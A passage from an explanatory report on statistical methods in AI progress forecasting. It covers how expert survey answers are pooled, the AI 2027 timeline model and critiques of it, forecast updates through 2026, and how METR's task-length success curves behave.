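| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row changes several things at once, but the 80% column helps separate their effects. If Adamczewski had averaged the first two curves, the result would have reached 80% between 2110 and 2843. His curve reaches it in 2103, earlier than either of them. Since the exact curves made little difference, the earlier date must come from using the median.

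The median has this effect because opinion is polarised. Around 2080 to 2100, the respondents' probabilities for the automation of all occupations form one cluster near zero and another near 100%. Suppose 60% of people say 1% and the other 40% say 99%. The mean is about 40% and the median is 1%. If 20% of the people move from the low cluster to the high one, the mean rises to about 60% and the median jumps to 99%. A median curve therefore starts later than a mean curve, rises more steeply and finishes earlier, so it has thinner tails on both sides. Adamczewski rates the effect of using the median instead of the mean as high, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

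### Averaging years and averaging odds

Another way to pool the answers is to take each probability in turn and average the years people gave for it. The raw answers show why this fails. These are the responses for machine intelligence from people who received fixed probabilities, in years from 2023:

| Chance of machine intelligence | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
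| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |

Most respondents gave between 15 and 100 years for 90% confidence, but the mean answer was about 457,000 years. Much of that mean comes from answers of "never" or "infinity", which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues entered as 100 million years, as they explain in the 2025 journal version of the paper. About 860 people received this form of the question, so four such answers would be enough to produce the mean. If the team had entered a billion years instead, the mean would have been about ten times as large.

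The mean of 1,310 years in the 50% row has a different explanation. A single "never" would have pushed it above 100,000 years, so it must come from very large but finite answers that add up to roughly a million years. The heavy tail here is in the distribution of answers across respondents, and the largest few answers determine the mean, as in the "catastrophe principle" described earlier. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem because every answer for a given date lies between 0% and 100%. Grace and colleagues report that the value they used for "never" had little effect on their results.

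Averaging probabilities also has a weakness, in that it barely distinguishes a small chance from a tiny one. In Adamczewski's example, one person says 1% and another says 10%, so the mean is 5.5%. If the first person instead says 0.1%, a tenth of the original estimate, the mean only falls to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds changes much more. It converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The two pairs of forecasts give about 3.2% and 1.0%. This greater sensitivity is desirable if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure, but not if they were overconfident.

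The method fails on this survey because some answers are 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% means odds of zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. An answer of 100% means infinite odds and forces the pooled result to 100%. If both answers occur, the result is undefined. Such answers are common. For example, the median chance given for the automation of all occupations within ten years was 0%. Many fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values.

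An analyst can still use the geometric mean of odds by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the pooled forecast then depends heavily on the replacement value. If nine people say 50% and one says 0%, treating the 0% as 1% gives a pooled forecast of 39%, and treating it as 0.01% gives 28%. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of the survey's probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when answers below 10% are raised to 10% and answers above 90% are lowered to 90%. He considers that adjustment extreme, since the survey explicitly asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

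### Beyond the middle of the pooled curve

Adamczewski's finding that the choice of curve family hardly matters applies only to the middle of the pooled curve, roughly from a 20% to an 80% chance. Respondents gave no answers at the far ends, so the curve's shape there depends on the family chosen, even when the curve passes exactly through three points.

The choice of curve can matter a lot for the question about occupations. Among people who received fixed periods, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. If a respondent gave all three answers, the curve would determine how the remaining 90% of the probability was distributed. Three families of curves fitted to the 20-year and 50-year answers distribute it as follows.

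| | Weibull | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of full automation by 2116 | 28% | 26% | 22% |
| Chance that it takes more than 500 years | 0.1% | 3% | 25% |

In 2116, the published 50% date, the three curves differ by at most six percentage points, and averaging over hundreds of people with different views reduces that difference further. But the chance of a wait longer than 500 years depends almost entirely on the family of curve chosen. A pooled curve built from lognormals could therefore reach 50% at nearly the same date as the published one and still have a much heavier late tail. Mean pooling would preserve that tail because each respondent's remaining probability counts towards the average, whereas median pooling would remove it unless about half the respondents shared it.

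The same gap exists at the early end, on a smaller scale. The 2023 survey reported a 10% chance of machine intelligence by 2027, but people who received fixed periods were not asked about any date before 2033, so their contribution to the 2027 figure is extrapolated backwards. A Weibull curve through their median answers for 10 and 40 years gives a 3.0% chance by 2027, and a lognormal curve gives 1.7%.

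AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024. In its *FAQ*, published in October 2025, AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon" and said the questions had stayed almost entirely the same from year to year. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cited the 2023 edition as the most recent large expert survey. AI Impacts may analyze the new edition differently. The 2025 journal paper kept the gamma fits and the mean, but Adamczewski says that AI Impacts plans to use his software for future editions, and the software lets the user choose both the curve family and the pooling rule.

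The dates from 2023 are now out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Fitting a different curve to the 2023 answers would have done little to correct this kind of error, because it hardly moves the middle of the forecast.

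## Which assumptions decided the AI 2027 forecast and its successors?

Some forecasters simulate AI progress to produce a distribution of dates, rather than surveying experts. The best-known example accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. This timeline was faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's authors, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

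Building such a simulation requires choosing a growth formula and a distribution for each uncertain input. Critics of the AI 2027 model attacked both choices. The growth formula had a large effect on the forecast, but the family of input distributions had very little.

### The April 2025 model

The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the two main forecasters, each supplied their own settings. The simpler of their two methods has five steps.

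1. Every run starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, so AI succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a human expert 15 minutes. This starting value came from tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.
2. The computer draws a doubling time for the horizon from a lognormal distribution with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
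3. It draws the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, also from a lognormal. Lifland's median was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
4. It picks a shape for the growth. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The other 10% went to growth that slows down.
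5. It works out when the horizon reaches the required length, adds some months for the AI to become fast and cheap, and then shortens the wait because AI will itself speed up AI research.

Thousands of runs with fresh draws produce a distribution of dates. With Lifland's settings, the median was August 2027.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of it concerns the superexponential runs. If T₀ is the first doubling time, then n doublings take

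T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.81T₀ + … = T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀/0.1, which is ten times the first doubling time. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Writing H₀ for the starting horizon, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀(1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(−6.6)

The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/0.1 for any value of H₀. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or 3.75 years.

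The next table shows how long it takes to reach the required horizon when the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The figures treat a working month as 167 hours and leave out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
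| 15 minutes | 1 trillion years | 19.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Under superexponential growth, raising the required horizon from ten years to a trillion years delays arrival by only eight months. The third step of the model, where Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80, therefore had little influence in these runs.

The same ceiling removes most of the late tail from the superexponential runs, which can be late only if the first doubling is slow. Even if T₀ is at its 90th percentile of 9 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 7.5 years. Before the months for cost and speed are added, fewer than one in a thousand of these runs could need more than 20 years, so almost all of the forecast's late tail came from the other 55% of runs. The superexponential runs also strongly influenced the median, because once nearly all of them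 had arrived, only about another 5% of all runs had to arrive for the total to reach half.

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, so the simulated AI began with essentially no ability. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The new starting point is lower by a factor of 60 billion, or about 36 doublings. Those doublings add about 13 years to an exponential run before any research speed-up, which is why the change delayed the median by several years.

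Lifland accepts the algebra but disputes the nanosecond test. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he argues that doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, not because time has passed. By his argument, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which the test did not do. Lengthening it shifts the whole curve to the right. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going back 36 doublings makes the first take about 16 years and puts the infinite horizon about 163 years away.

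That is a fair defence of the starting point, but it does not make the forecast depend any more on the required horizon. The actual forecast started at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and from there the ceiling applies however demanding a superhuman coder's job is.

The forecast's starting point is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the AI 2027 scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work, and finds that the scenario's horizons are 111 and 114 times too long. A factor of 111 is about seven doublings. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, starting that much lower would delay an exponential run by two and a half years and a superexponential run by four months. If the first doubling also lengthens, as Lifland recommends, the superexponential delay becomes almost four years. Real work is messier than METR's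 tests, so the two horizons may not measure the same ability. Even if they do, a correction this large could delay the forecast by months or by years, depending on how the curve should respond to it, which remains unsettled.

### Is superexponential growth plausible?

The AI Futures Project has two main arguments that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. First, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition. If a finite amount of computing power and software progress can produce such an AI, the curve must rise faster than an exponential at some point. Second, moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings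 should be easier.

The first argument is not enough to support the model, because growth could stay close to exponential for years and turn upwards only near the end. Lifland concedes this is conceivable, though he expects the upturn to appear earlier. titotal doubts that the skills argument applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

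Neither argument yields the 10% figure, which the original model used in every superexponential run. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, halving the figure to 5% doubles the time to an infinite horizon from 3.75 years to 7.5 years. Lifland later estimated the figure from his own sense of how hard coding projects of various lengths are, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. With the same first doubling, the infinite horizon is 64 months away at 7% and 15 months away at 30%.

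Past data cannot choose the curve either. METR's series had only 11 points at the time. titotal fitted the superexponential formula to them and also fitted a different accelerating curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 one curve gives an infinite horizon and the other gives a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. They reach Lifland's ten-year requirement at these dates:

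| Story about the trend | Ten-year horizon reached |
|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential with research speed-ups | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster 2024–2025 rate | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never |

titotal endorses none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog. The two sides differ over what to do next. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that a precise one would only encourage overconfidence. Lifland replied that people deciding, say, whether to start law school must assume something about AI's arrival, and that an explicit model beats an unstated guess.

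### An error in the research speed-up

Even the runs labelled exponential curved upwards in calendar time, because the model let AI accelerate its own development. It multiplied the pace of software research by a factor that started at about 1.1 and rose, with Lifland's settings, to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the code used their geometric mean, 3.06. titotal ran the formula backwards and found that it made research in 2022 slower than it would have been without AI.

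Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those is 0.87, so the multiplier at the halfway point should have been 1.87. This correction changed only how quickly the curve rose between two agreed endpoints, but it made the median nine months later, a larger effect than most of the inputs people argued about had. After the AI Futures Project fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and a few it had found itself, the median with Lifland's settings went from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

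### Did lognormal doubling times create the fast forecasts?

Johnson also argued that a lognormal is the wrong distribution for a doubling time and gives far too much probability to extremely fast doublings. He proposed an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

The swap makes almost no difference to the 4.5-month doubling time in the method above. The chance of a doubling time below 2.5 months is about 10% under both families. Lifland had the two curves plotted and found them very similar. Johnson then narrowed the complaint to a second lognormal, in the group's preferred and more complicated method. In that method, the forecasters first guess when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then set a doubling time for the period afterwards. They put the 10th percentile of that doubling time at half a month and the 90th at 18 months.

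| Doubling time after RE-Bench | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.5 months | 0.44 months |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 90th percentile | 18 months | 18.7 months |
| Chance below 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| Chance below 3 days | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Johnson was right about the extreme end, where the lognormal gives a doubling time below three days over twenty times the probability that the inverse Gaussian does. But fewer than one run in a hundred has a doubling time that short. Over the range that produces most of the early dates, the inverse Gaussian gives shorter doubling times, with a lower median and more of them under a month. Replacing the lognormal in the way he first proposed would probably have made the forecast slightly earlier.

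Johnson's later, better version of the argument concerns the spread. The mean doubling time lengthens from 5.4 months at the start of the simulation to 8 months after RE-Bench, but the 10th percentile shortens from 2.5 months to 0.5. In Johnson's view, uncertainty had stopped representing a lack of knowledge and had become the main source of fast timelines. If the forecasters had kept the 8-month mean but used the starting distribution's narrower relative spread, the 10th percentile would have been 3.7 months with either of the two distribution families.

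The wide spread is defensible, since nobody knew how fast AI would be improving at a stage it had not reached, and a factor of six in either direction reflects that uncertainty. But short doubling times affect the result more than long ones. Very long doubling times only push a late date later, while very short ones make that whole part of the simulation finish almost at once. Someone who widens an interval out of modesty can therefore forecast a substantial chance of early arrival without having any evidence for it.

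### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The simulation then follows research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. At that point a Superhuman AI Researcher can run AI research without people. In the last stage AI improves itself, and it reaches superintelligence within months in some runs but stalls in others until more computing power becomes available.

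The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from smaller research speed-ups before that point, and less came from new data about AI. The model also allows growth in computing power and staff to slow, which makes long waits possible. It still assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, by a median of 8%, but now measures doublings in effective compute instead of time. The forecast still depends on this setting. When one user set it to zero, so that horizons grew exponentially with effective compute, the Automated Coder did not arrive until 2042.

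The late tail of the published forecast came partly from Lifland's judgment rather than from the model. With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and moved the 90th percentile to 2085.

Three updates followed within a year. These are the medians from each round, for the superhuman coder in the first row and the Automated Coder in the rest:

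| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to METR's revised measurements and to strong new models. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

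In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced their reliance on time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They listed two weaknesses that titotal had stressed. Nobody knows what horizon full automation requires, and the forecast depends heavily on how superexponential the trend is. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expected the gain to double every five months and put the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

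With so few doublings left, the shape of the trend matters much less. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would be 18 months instead of 21. The same assumption shortened the wait by three years when the target was 16 doublings away. The authors found that extrapolating uplift, revenue or time horizons gave similar dates, which they took as mildly encouraging.

### Two forecasts with different tails

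The August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Times in the next table are in months from publication. On a lognormal curve, the median divided by the 10th percentile equals the 90th percentile divided by the median.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median ÷ 10th | 90th ÷ median |
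|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 (5 months) | Nov 2027 (15 months) | Apr 2030 (44 months) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 (5 months) | Jan 2029 (29 months) | Jan 2050 (281 months) | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Lifland | Jun 2027 (10 months) | Jan 2030 (41 months) | Oct 2070 (530 months) | 4.1 | 12.9 |

Kokotajlo's two ratios are nearly equal, so a lognormal fits these three points well. A log-logistic fits them about as well but gives a 0.8% chance that the wait lasts past the start of 2040, compared with 0.3% for the lognormal.

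Lifland's forecast has a much heavier late tail. His 90th percentile is October 2070. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile in August 2040 and would leave only a 1% chance of arrival after October 2070. Three percentiles cannot establish how the tail behaves in the limit, but these look consistent with a mixture in which progress usually continues at about its present pace and sometimes stalls for decades, as one would expect from a model where growth in computing power can run out.

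Comparing medians misses most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. They would give similar advice about a project that produces results within a year. But Lifland gives a project that needs until 2035 a substantial chance of finishing in time, while Kokotajlo gives it very little.

### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend, using an index that combines scores from many tests.

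凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results. The index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. The estimated ratio of the new rate to the old was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and stressed that this was very uncertain. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version omits the supporting evidence.

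Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated these numbers into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (roughly, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.7). They then checked their model's forecasts from less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

The group's new forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. For the new forecasts, the group tried several simple extrapolations and reran the old model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

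| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

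The filtered result deserves caution because the filter, in Kokotajlo's version, discards more than 96% of the runs. The remaining runs come from the far tail of the August forecast, so the February date depends on unusual combinations of inputs, which the authors had little reason to examine when they chose the distributions. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, produced later dates because it implies slower growth between May and November than in most of the remaining runs.

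The observation has other possible explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, finds that METR's data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that computing power for experiments, rather than training, probably drove part of the acceleration. If AI's share were 40% instead of 80%, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.4. Tadepalli adds that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show that automated researchers could quickly master every other kind of work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the direction of the update but still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

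### A thin tail or a wrong centre?

If METR's estimate is right, the August model's fast tail might have been too thin, or the whole model might have been too slow. Thickening the tail would fix the first problem by adding some very early dates, with little change to the median. Fixing the second would require moving the centre, which brings the whole forecast forward.

A single outcome can be evidence of whether a forecast had the wrong centre or too thin a tail. Suppose one alternative to the August model keeps its median but triples the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more, to 12%, while another moves the median to 1.7 and so gives 50%. The observation raises the odds of the second alternative by a factor of about four relative to the first, and by at least twelve relative to the original model. A wrong centre is therefore the better explanation, unless there were strong reasons to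 trust the old one. But a well-calibrated forecaster will see a 4% event about once in 25 tries, and a model with many outputs has many chances for one to look surprising.

Other misses in 2026 also suggest that the error was in the centre of the forecasts. In January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The AI Futures Project moved its median dates earlier in both April and August. These revisions add little independent evidence, because everyone was reacting to the same few models. The longer record is mixed. The group had moved its dates later during 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*,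 found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

The fault may also lie in how the model links capability to speed-up. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the model's structure and its inputs, but reached no firm conclusion. They consider coding by systems that have almost reached the Automated Coder milestone one of the more likely sources of the fault. They also infer that each additional point of general capability has recently sped up research more than it used to.

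This affects how to read the February 2027 date. In the old model, a 1.7-fold research speed-up rarely occurs until the milestones are very close, so filtering for it selects runs in which they are about to arrive. If AI well short of them can already speed up research this much, the milestones could still be further off. Giving the model's inputs fatter tails would not correct its mistake about when the speed-up occurs.

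## How does an AI agent's success rate fall as tasks get longer?

The time horizons in the AI 2027 forecast and its successors come from a curve that METR fits to test results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, attempts a set of tasks, and METR estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon usually reported is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR has plenty of data near that point but very little at success rates such as 99%, which many practical uses require, so the estimates at those rates come from the curve's formula.

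### From test results to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds or less, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Staff estimated the length of tasks that had no successful timed attempt. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a fail.

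METR fits a logistic curve to these results, using the logarithm of task length. In terms of the length itself, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls. This is the log-logistic survival function, so it has a power-law tail with α = β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two horizons give a β of about 1, so doubling the length of an already very long task roughly halves the chance of success.

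Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, and the 80% horizon every 213 days. With a larger suite of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

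### Constant or falling hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a task consists of many small steps, and an agent that fails any of them fails the task. If the chance of failure per minute of human working time is constant, success decays exponentially:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. On this curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

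Human success rates fell more slowly than they would under a constant hazard. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. At 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, a constant hazard would have given them a 0.4% success rate, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine testers of different ability.

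In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. It adds a shape parameter k to Ord's formula:

S(t) = exp(−0.693 (t/h)^k)

As in an arrival forecast, a k below 1 means that the hazard falls over time. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k was not clearly related to capability. Hamilton suggests that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while AI agents keep making errors throughout. He cautions that the data are limited.

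In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that he changed his mind and accepted the result because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The Weibull fits better than the exponential, but no better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven, and an overall comparison slightly favoured the logistic. Like the Weibull, METR's curve can have a steadily falling hazard, and does whenever β is 1 or less, but the two curves have different tails. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible apart from the data. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high reliability could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

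### What an agent with a one-hour horizon can do

The next table applies the three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The logistic slope is 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% horizon | 5 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
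| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 1 in a trillion | 0.2% | 2.4% |

An 80% success rate may be good enough for work that someone will review anyway. At that threshold, an agent could be given roughly the same jobs under all three curves, such as METR's nine-minute task of fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation.

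But if a company leaves an agent unattended and can tolerate only one failure in a hundred, then under a constant hazard it can hand over jobs of nearly a minute, about as long as looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Under the Weibull, it can hand over jobs only slightly longer than the three-second question about shell scripts. The Weibull's 99% horizon in this example is a twelfth of the logistic's, and Ord puts the ratio at a twentieth for the curves fitted to METR's data. The gap depends on the curve's slope as well as its family. A logistic curve with slope 0.83 falls as steeply as the Weibull at the one-hour mark, and its 99% horizon is 14 seconds.

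The ranking changes for long tasks, where a falling hazard raises the success rate. If checking an answer takes little effort, someone can rerun the agent until it succeeds. With independent attempts, an eight-hour task takes an average of 256 attempts under a constant hazard, 11 under the Weibull and 9 under the logistic. This difference could determine whether the agent is worth using. A 40-hour task takes about 570 attempts under the Weibull and 41 under the logistic, so these two curves lead to different decisions although they fit METR's data about equally well.

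### Easy and hard tasks in the same data

A falling hazard in METR's data does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. These analyses compare success rates on different tasks and do not use the time at which an agent goes wrong. Longer tasks may differ from shorter ones in how hard they are per minute.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard, with a constant hazard within each group. The agent succeeds on 80% of easy one-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones. The combined success rate is

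S(t) = ½(0.8^t) + ½(0.2^t)

with t in hours. At one hour, it is 50%. At eight hours, it is 8.4%, almost the same as the Weibull's 9% and about twenty times what a single constant hazard would give. Nearly all the successes at that length come from easy tasks. The average hazard has therefore fallen, although the agent's chance of failing in the next minute of any particular task has not changed. This is the same effect that turned uncertainty about a constant hazard into a heavy-tailed arrival forecast.

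The two-group mixture does not match the Weibull at short task lengths. Its 99% horizon is 40 seconds, compared with three seconds for the Weibull. To get down to three seconds, the mixture would have to include some tasks that the agent tends to fail almost immediately.

Repeated runs suggest that such differences between tasks are large. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, six independent runs would all agree about 3% of the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs across 26 AI systems were unanimous, while a logistic model with independent runs predicted about 60%. This shows that task length leaves out much of what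 makes a task hard for a particular AI, but it does not settle whether the hazard also falls within a task.

The mixture makes retrying much less useful than the earlier calculation suggests. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. For GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the figure would be closer to two-thirds, because it keeps failing the same tasks.

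*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) studies this pattern over repeated attempts. On any one problem, the chance that n independent attempts all fail falls exponentially with n. The average of this chance over many problems can fall more slowly, as a power of n, if enough of them have a success rate close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(n + 1), as in Laplace's rule. It is still about 1% after 100 attempts, whereas a problem with a 50% success rate would almost certainly be solved within ten.

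### How much the curve affects published horizons

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested about a dozen ways of fitting its data, including Weibull curves and methods with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon, reasonable choices changed that horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. When METR held back groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI did best, with the Weibull and the original logistic close behind.

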